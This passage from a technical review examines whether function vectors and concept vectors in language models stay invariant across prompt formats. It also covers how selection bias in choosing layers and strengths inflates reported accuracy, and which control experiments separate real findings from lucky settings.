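Transfer tests don't show whether two presentations of a task produce the same vector. That depends on whether the vectors point in the same direction and whether the same attention heads produce them. The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

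### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

*Causality ≠ Invariance* presents seven tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation, in three formats. Two are open-ended, one in English and one in French or Spanish. The third is multiple choice, where the model sees a word with four options and must give the letter of the right one. The study used 50 prompts for each task and format, 1,050 in total, and computed a separate function vector for each prompt in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

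The vectors cluster mainly by format. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same task are nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format have a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even across seven tasks. A multiple-choice antonym vector is therefore much closer to a multiple-choice plural vector than to an open-ended antonym vector.

Changing the prompt's language affects the vector less than changing its format. In an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that vectors from open-ended prompts cluster by task across languages, while vectors from multiple-choice prompts cluster together regardless of task.

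Multiple-choice and open-ended prompts may produce different vectors because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the answer. In the earlier study, the heads behind the function vector were especially sensitive to whether the model had to pick the answer from the prompt or produce a new word. It is less likely that the vectors differ because multiple-choice answers are letters and open-ended answers are words. When the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts to require the word itself, those vectors still formed their own cluster.

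### A small cosine can hide a shared part

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still have the whole task in common. Suppose a function vector is the sum of a format part $b$ and a task part $t$, that all these parts are perpendicular to each other, and that every format part has the same length, as does every task part. The two cosines are then

$$\cos(\text{same format, different task}) = \frac{|b|^2}{|b|^2 + |t|^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{same task, different format}) = \frac{|t|^2}{|b|^2 + |t|^2}$$

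Suppose each vector is the sum of a task part and a format part, and the format part makes up 0.90 of the squared length, which makes it three times as long as the task part. If the two formats' parts are at right angles to each other and to the task part, the vectors for the same task in the two formats have a cosine similarity of only 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees, even though their task parts are identical.

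*Causality ≠ Invariance* argues that if a task had a shared direction across formats, the cosine similarity between its function vectors should reveal it. The paper takes the lack of such similarity as evidence that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". In this example, however, the cosine could easily miss a shared direction. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would remove $b$ and show whether the task parts agree.

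*From Stories to Features* (2026), which studied a different kind of vector, suggests that format can act as such a common offset. It extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of concepts using several chat formats. Changing the format moved the vectors in similar ways. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the movement, compared with less than 1% if the movement had been random.

The best evidence that function vectors from different formats share a usable task component comes from patching between formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* took each head's average output in one format and inserted it into a prompt that used another format and had demonstrations that no longer showed the task. The table gives the largest average increase in the probability of the right answer from patching any single head in Llama 3.1 70B.

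| Output from | Inserted into | Largest effect of one head | Top five heads also in the standard top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

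A head's output from a multiple-choice prompt can thus restore an open-ended task, although the function vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal. A head's output from an open-ended prompt does little to restore a multiple-choice task. It may lack something that multiple choice requires, such as matching the right word to its letter, or a single head may have little influence on multiple-choice prompts in general.

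The formats share only some of their important heads. In separate rankings for each format within the same model, three heads were in the top ten for all three formats. Six of the top ten for multiple choice were in neither of the other lists.

### Choosing heads by what they represent

The standard score selects heads whose outputs change the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also selects heads whose outputs are similar whenever the task is the same. For each head $a$, the researchers compute the cosine between its outputs on every pair of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$, then correlate these cosines with an indicator of whether the two prompts share a task:

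$$\text{score}(a) = \rho\big(\cos(a(p_i), a(p_j)),\; \mathbb{1}[\text{task}_i = \text{task}_j]\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A head scores highly if its output for an English antonym prompt is more similar to its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output for an English plural prompt. The score does not measure whether the head affects the answer. A *concept vector* is the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs.

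The top five heads selected by the two methods do not overlap in any of the four models, and the top twenty share at most four. The lists overlap more further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of the top 100 heads appear in both lists, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten.

Both kinds of head lie in similar layers, so the best injection layer would not distinguish them. In the earlier study, concept vectors worked best when injected at layer 14 of 32 in the 8B model (relative depth 0.44) and layer 31 of 80 in the 70B model (0.39).

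Concept vectors change much less with the format. Opiełka and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Some of this stability follows from the selection, which picks from a thousand or more heads the few that best group prompts by task. But the same method yielded no stable vector for "previous" and "next" when the items changed from weekdays and months to arbitrary strings of words or letters.

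### What concept vectors gain and lose

Steering is a more independent test, because concept heads are selected without regard to their effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Invariance* uses prompts with three demonstrations of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation. The model tends to continue translating, and the vector has to make it perform the first task instead.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gives 49% probability to the start of its French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows what each antonym vector promotes most.

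| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The French function vector therefore conveys both the right task and a language. The multiple-choice vector promotes the bracket that comes before an answer letter, which is useless in this prompt. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts promote French words almost as much as those from French prompts do, so the language part seems to mean something like "not English", and the prompt seems to determine which other language is used.

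Across all the tasks, function vectors have larger effects when the extraction and test formats match, and concept vectors have smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differ. Concept vectors extracted from English prompts produced Spanish antonyms when the test prompt was in Spanish.

However, concept vectors do almost nothing in zero-shot prompts, so they fail the usual test of a task vector. The mixed prompts already contain three demonstrations of the target task, so a vector only needs to strengthen one of the two tasks shown. The paper suggests that concept vectors, unlike function vectors, cannot start a task and can only adjust the balance between tasks already in the prompt. It leaves open whether concept heads recognize the task before other heads carry it out or are a backup that normally has little influence.

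### Instructions and demonstrations

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" specifies a task without any example pairs. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and from example pairs for about 50 tasks. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. To score the attention heads, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text, such as a fragment of Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.

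Vectors taken from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models when injected a third of the way up the network. But they come mostly from different heads. Of the 20 heads selected for each kind of prompt, seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. This overlap is still far more than chance, which would give less than one shared head in either size.

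The shared heads tend to be in later layers, where their outputs for instructions and demonstrations are also more similar. In the base models, the heads selected only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than those selected only for demonstrations, but in the instruction-tuned models the two groups are at almost the same depth.

In the four main models, the top 20 heads also have an average effect 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for demonstrations as for instructions. Heads with small effects are harder to rank, which could lower the overlap even if both kinds of prompt used the same heads. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads changed little with the length of the instruction or the choice of uninformative text, so noise is probably not the main reason for the low overlap. The scoring method could still matter. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and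 colleagues (2026) found that choosing heads by a gradient-based method made instruction vectors substantially more accurate, which suggests that the standard score misses some useful heads.

Instruction heads also keep more of their effect across formats than demonstration heads do, which the overlap count doesn't show. In the instruction-tuned 8B model, the average effect of instruction heads is 0.0067 on instruction prompts and 0.0037 on demonstration prompts, a drop of less than half. The average effect of demonstration heads falls from 0.0147 on demonstration prompts to 0.0019 on instruction prompts, which is 13% of the original. The model therefore seems to make some use of instruction heads when it learns from demonstrations, but much less use of demonstration heads when it follows instructions.

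Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either one alone in three of the four main models. The exception was the base 8B model, for which the default injection layer was a poor choice. The improvement could mean that the vectors contain different information, but it could also occur because adding two vectors makes a stronger intervention. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, accuracy was sometimes as high as when they added both vectors. Scaling the combined vector to the length of a single one would distinguish between the two explanations.

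### Other heads are mostly shared

Heads can also be compared by the words their outputs encode. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, which examines 17 simple tasks, mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They decoded each head's output into words and looked for heads whose words describe the task. The output of one head in layer 16 decodes to words like "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt that only lists countries with their capitals.

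On average, 73% of these *lexical task heads* were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its ten top words describes the task in at least 10% of the prompts. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Davidson and colleagues' four out of 20. The patching result is stronger evidence. Scaling up the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt and inserting them into zero-shot prompts had similar effects, while outputs from a related task did not restore the target task.

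These heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism. The two studies are compatible because a model can use some heads for a task in any prompt format and others only for demonstrations or only for instructions. The selection method determines which heads a researcher finds.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

In the earlier pilot study, which covered three tasks, Nadaf found that the more similar the vectors from two templates were, the worse they tended to transfer. Across 2,688 combinations of template pair and layer in the base Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572. If the direction of a vector determined what it does, this correlation should be positive.

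The negative correlation came from pooling antonyms, where the vectors worked, with capitalization and sentiment, where they almost always failed even in their own templates. The failed vectors were very similar to each other, probably because they contained mostly formatting, so pooling the tasks paired high similarity with failure. Within individual tasks, the correlations were only −0.15, −0.10 and +0.25.

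Across twelve tasks and six models, Nadaf found pooled correlations of −0.20 to +0.13 between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy. The task alone explains 40–58% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity raises that by at most 1.1 percentage points. Nadaf concludes that once the task is known, similarity gives essentially no information about transfer.

That is fair as a general rule, but the correlations within tasks are not all close to zero:

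| Task | Llama base | Gemma base | Gemma instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.34 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Capitalization | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Past tense | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| Object's color | +0.28 | −0.14 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.59 |
| Country to capital | +0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.28 |
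| First letter | −0.35 | −0.03 | +0.12 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| All twelve tasks pooled | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.13 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

The regression fits one slope for all tasks, so positive and negative relationships partly cancel out. For object colors in the instruction-tuned Mistral, the cosine alone would explain about a third of the variance. Antonyms, capitalization and past tense have positive correlations in all five models. Similarity may therefore help a little on some tasks, but a researcher can't know in advance which ones.

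Judging by the number of data points, these correlations also pool 16 or more layers. A vector injected at too late a layer transfers badly however similar it is to the other template's vector, so pooling could hide a relationship that exists within each layer. The pilot study separated the layers, and of its 48 combinations of task and layer, nine had a significant positive correlation and one a significant negative one. Repeating this layer-by-layer analysis with the twelve tasks would be a better test than the pooled regression.

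The cosine similarity between two templates' task vectors cannot fully explain how well the vectors transfer, because it is the same in both directions, while transfer also depends on which template receives the vector.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses the cosine differently, to measure how well the activation differences behind a single vector agree with each other. More agreement does seem to predict stronger and more reliable steering. This measures how noisy the vector is, whereas Nadaf compares two finished vectors.

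### Different directions, same behavior

Later layers don't respond equally to every part of a vector. If they respond to the task part $t$ and mostly ignore the format part $b$, two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 can trigger the same task. Antonym and plural vectors from the same format are similar because the shared $b$ makes up most of each vector, but their small task parts make the model perform different tasks.

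*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of equivalence for five behavioral traits in two models. Adding an orthogonal component to a vector, or extracting it by another method, left its effect on behavior essentially the same. As with trained vectors, successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses the vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability* finds that vectors from different types of prompt perform similarly on average, although those from each type move 29–43% of samples in the wrong direction. Similar averages can hide differences between the vectors if they fail on different samples.

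Function vectors can therefore be robust to the template, as Todd and colleagues describe them, without being invariant to format. Their description is about behavior after a change in the words and punctuation around open-ended questions. The vectors' direction does vary with format, and it differs most sharply after a larger change, from open-ended questions to multiple choice.

The two findings would conflict only if later layers needed the whole vector. Researchers could test this by subtracting the average multiple-choice vector from the multiple-choice antonym vector and injecting the difference into an open-ended prompt. If the model wrote "sweet" after "salty" instead of an opening bracket, the two formats would share a task direction that the model can use. If it wrote neither, the part of the vector that encodes the task would probably depend on the format.

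## How much of a reported accuracy comes from picking the best settings?

Researchers usually report a task vector's accuracy at the layer, strength or number of heads that scored best. Every measured score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. This *selection bias* makes the best setting look better than it is, even if the researcher made no mistake.

### Eight equally good layers

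Suppose a vector has a true accuracy of 70% at each of eight layers, and a researcher tests each layer on 50 development queries. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured score and the true one, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. If the errors at the eight layers are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.42 standard errors above the truth. The researcher would then report about 79% for a vector that is right 70% of the time.

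In practice, researchers test every layer on the same queries, which reduces the bias. An easy set of queries raises all eight scores together and favors no layer. Only queries that one layer gets right and another gets wrong can put one ahead. If any two layers disagree in this way on a fraction $d$ of $n$ queries, the best of eight scores will be too high by about

$$1.42\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

For 32 layers, the factor is 2.07 instead of 1.42. With 50 queries, this gives:

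| Queries on which two layers disagree | Bias, best of 8 layers | Bias, best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent errors) | 9.2 points | 13.4 points |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 9.3 points |
| 10% | 4.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 2% | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |

The bias is also smaller if one layer is much better than the rest, because the others then rarely win by luck.

Testing the chosen layer on held-out queries removes the bias from the accuracy. In the example, all eight layers would score about 70% on average on these queries, so the chosen layer's score is no evidence that it matters more than the others.

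To show that the chosen layer is better than the others, a researcher has to test them all on queries that weren't used to choose it. If one layer is right and another wrong on 20% of queries, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 6.3 points with 50 queries and 2 points with 500. A five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better unless the test uses several hundred queries.

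### How studies choose their settings

A researcher can choose one layer for all tasks or a separate layer for each. A shared layer, such as Tikhonov and colleagues' layer 15, is chosen using far more data, so luck has little influence on the choice. Choosing a layer for each task helps tasks that work best at a layer other than the shared one, but each choice is noisier because it uses less data. Li and colleagues used 50 queries per task, as in the worked example, and Xiong and colleagues used 100.

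Studies also differ in whether they report accuracy on the same queries they used to choose the settings. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) selects the number of heads and the strength on 256 examples, then fixes both before testing on 400 others. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) similarly uses 192 prompts to find heads, 200 pairs of prompts to validate them and 500 held-out prompts for the final evaluation.

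| Study | Settings searched | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | None by default; inject about a third of the way up | At the default layer |
| Hendel and colleagues | Layer | At the layer chosen on a development set |
| Wang and colleagues | Layer and strength | Highest on the test prompts |
| Nadaf | Layer and eight strengths, then finer steps around the best | Highest over all layers and strengths |
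| Da Silva and colleagues, function vector | Layer, eight strengths and eight head counts | Highest on 50 test pairs |

Reporting the highest score biases a comparison less when both sides get the same search over settings. Wang and colleagues compared real function vectors with ones they rebuilt from individual demonstrations, and they took the best score for both, so much of the bias should cancel. The bias remains when either score is compared with zero-shot or few-shot accuracy, which involves no search.

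Searching for the best setting can also hide cases where a vector lowers accuracy. Nadaf reports that average accuracy with a vector fell below the zero-shot baseline in at most 1% of cases. But if a vector lowers accuracy at most settings, the search can pick a weak strength at a layer where the vector has almost no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a vector would lower accuracy at a setting chosen in advance.

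### Changing the heads and the injection

Some studies vary the method itself. Pham and colleagues tested all four combinations of two ways to choose attention heads and two ways to inject their outputs. They used vectors derived from instructions in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and kept 20 heads in each case.

The first method chooses heads by the standard patching score of Todd and colleagues. The second uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which traces the model's answer backwards through the network to estimate what contributed to it. Pham and colleagues marked the words that define each task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and chose the heads whose attention to those words contributed most to the answer. This needs one forward and one backward pass per example instead of a forward pass for every head, and was about 500 times as fast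 on average.

When Pham and colleagues used the same heads for all tasks, the relevance method also raised average accuracy in every model and with both injection methods, by up to 19.4 points. Capitalization and translation worked to a meaningful degree only with this method. When they chose heads separately for each task, the standard score did about as well. The standard method may therefore do worse with shared heads because it averages scores over tasks, which can leave out heads that matter for only a few of them.

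Relevance propagation and patching selected mostly different heads because they measure different things. A difference in speed alone doesn't explain the result, since a fast approximation can select nearly the same heads as full patching. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a 95% overlap between the top 20 heads from full patching and the top 20 from a gradient-based estimate of the same effect.

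Pham and colleagues either summed the heads' outputs and injected the sum at the best layer, or injected each output at its own head. Injecting the outputs separately was better in every comparison, by up to 15.6 points. Choosing the best layer can't explain this result, since only the summed vector had a layer to choose. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a similar advantage in Gemma 2 2B, where separate injection averaged 57.0% and the summed vector 44.2% over 72 paired comparisons. The same method of selecting heads did best with both kinds of injection.

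In GPT-J, by contrast, the two injections did about equally well on most of the six tasks that Todd and colleagues tested with vectors from demonstrations, so the size of the advantage may depend on the model, the tasks or the source of the vector.

### Fitting a vector without labeled queries

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* starts from a different criterion. A good task vector should make the model assign the same probabilities to possible answers as it would after reading the demonstrations. The paper measures the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

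$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Researchers can compute this gap without knowing the correct answers to the queries. Across four older methods, accuracy tended to be higher when the gap was smaller, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. A researcher could therefore choose the layer with the smallest gap on a large set of unlabeled queries, which would make the choice depend less on luck.

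The paper uses the criterion to design a new method, the *linear task vector*. It takes 256 unlabeled queries and records the last token's final-layer state for each, once with 30 demonstrations in the prompt and once without. It then fits a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two states from the zero-shot state. For a new query $x$, the vector to add is

$$v(x) = W h_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)$$

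Each query gets its own vector, and the matrix contains almost 17 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This makes the method much more flexible than a single fixed vector. It always works at the final layer, so there is no layer to select.

The tests cover eight text classification benchmarks and five models. Average accuracies for two of the models were:

| Method | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
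|---|---|---|
| No vector | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Attention and feed-forward outputs at every layer | 60.4% | 66.4% |
| Hidden state from one layer | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| State vector | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| Linear task vector | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Few-shot prompt | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The new method had the highest average in all five models. Its settings matter little, since accuracy was 75.2% at all three values of the regularization parameter the paper tested, and halving the number of queries lowered accuracy by only half a point. The small size of this grid is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings.

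The ranking of the older methods is less certain. The method that works at every layer normally tunes its strengths on labeled data, but here it used default values. The function vector hardly improves on the zero-shot prompt in LLaMA 2 13B, although it had large effects on Todd and colleagues' word tasks. One reason may be that the scoring considers only the permitted labels, so a vector can't gain accuracy just by making the model answer in the right format.

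### Results across up to 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tense, capitals and translation. They counted how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model had when given five demonstrations.

| Share of few-shot accuracy reached | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
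| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, layer search | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Whether task vectors or function vectors look better depends on how many settings are searched. At the 90% level, task vectors succeed more often than function vectors with default settings, but less often than function vectors with a full search. In a 32-layer model, the full search covers up to 2,048 settings for a function vector, compared with 32 for a task vector. Some of the function vectors' improvement is probably real, because they can be too weak at their default strength. The rest could be selection bias, and the best score on the same 50 pairs used to choose the settings doesn't show how much comes from each.

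However, this bias strengthens Da Silva and colleagues' main conclusion that both methods are unreliable, because searching for the best settings makes the methods look more reliable than they are. Even with the best settings, function vectors failed to reach half the few-shot accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

Results differ by family and size in ways that are hard to predict:

- Task vectors worked fairly well on all the tasks in GPT-J, which agrees with Hendel and colleagues, but failed on many tasks in Qwen2 7B. They also worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.
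- Function vectors had varying success in Gemma 2 and did especially badly in its 27B version. In many models, they were poor at translating from English.
- On capitals, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough for nearly the best accuracy. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had little effect with fewer than 128 of 1,024 heads and kept improving up to 512.

Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and other design features, but found no pattern that explains the failures. The Mistral result also shows that the default recipe can fail because it keeps too few heads, even when a function vector built from more heads works.

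Instruction tuning and related post-training improved function vectors on average but tended to weaken task vectors. Nadaf's vectors also improved, by 21 points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Nadaf adds whole-state vectors to the model's states instead of replacing the states, which may explain part of the difference from task vectors. But the prompts also name the task, which should help an instruction-tuned model.

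Some gaps between model families are too large for selection bias to explain. Nadaf's best accuracy on naming a word's category was 8.5% in the base Llama and 90.2% in the base Gemma. The best accuracy on capitalization was at least 41% in every Llama and Gemma model but below 9% in both Mistral models. Studies that each tested a single family could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether these tasks have a vector.

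### A vector for the wrong task

A vector can also pass the usual checks without encoding the task its name suggests. In a 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, researchers used prompts with examples of moving a month forward by a fixed number $k$, such as "March" to "June" for $k = 3$. They extracted vectors for every shift from 0 to 11, both as a sum of attention-head outputs and as a hidden state. Some prompts used only a few months as example inputs.

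The vectors passed three checks. The model could perform the task from the demonstrations, vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and injecting the vectors raised accuracy. Yet many of the vectors made the model name the month just before or after the one in the query, whatever the value of $k$.

To detect this, the researchers subtracted the share of neighboring months from the share of correct answers. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the right answer is the month itself or a neighbor. The results for the attention-head vectors were:

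| Months in the demonstrations | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Correct minus neighboring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The worst set still raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. A vector that got only the shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right would score 3 out of 12, or 25%, so an average can look like partial success when the vector fails on nearly all the other shifts. High stability didn't rule out this failure either, because the faulty vectors were slightly more consistent than those from all 12 months.

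None of the 672 combinations of layer, strength and vector gave a positive margin for the faulty vectors. The hidden-state method did even worse, with a negative margin for all six sets, including the one with all 12 months. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, so it doesn't show how common such vectors are, but it does show that researchers need to look at the wrong answers as well as measure accuracy.

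### Checks that separate a finding from a setting

A full grid of results shows whether settings near the best one also score well. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so an isolated high score is more likely to be luck. Da Silva and colleagues published such grids for every model and task. Task vectors often had high accuracy at their best layer but low average accuracy across layers, which suggests that their performance depends strongly on the layer.

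A near-best range should include every layer that the data can't distinguish from the best. With 50 queries, if two layers disagree on 20% of them, the range could include layers as much as 12 points below the best. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* makes a related check in its small models, comparing error at the selected layer with error at every other layer to rule out the possibility that the selected layer is only marginally better.

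The simplest control is to measure accuracy without the vector. Nadaf counts a task as working if accuracy with the vector exceeds 10%, but the base Llama already exceeds 10% without it on six of the nine tasks that qualify. A threshold on the improvement over that baseline would be more informative.

Applying vectors from other tasks tests whether the effect is specific to the task. An antonym vector from the same template has much the same formatting as a capitals vector, so if both improve accuracy on capitals, the improvement doesn't come from information about capitals. Researchers should search the same layers and strengths for the control as for the real vector. Otherwise, they compare the real vector's best score with a control score that wasn't selected in the same way.

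Comparing a task vector with a random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This comparison makes sense when the vector is added to a hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with random numbers, however, would probably ruin the model's output and make almost any real vector look good by comparison. Random data can also give the wrong thresholds. In the month experiment, they were about 150 times too low for two tests and 100 times too high for another, compared with thresholds from real vectors with shuffled labels.

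Random heads are also a useful control when a method selects attention heads. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering a model's reasoning through eight selected heads raised accuracy by 18.7 points. Steering randomly chosen heads with the same kind of direction left accuracy within a third of a point of the baseline.

Prompts with shuffled labels, which researchers already use to score attention heads, are the closest control for the demonstrations. Shuffling keeps the template, the vocabulary and the type of answer, but removes the rule that connects inputs to outputs. If a vector extracted from these prompts worked as well as the original vector, the original's accuracy would not be evidence that it encodes the rule.
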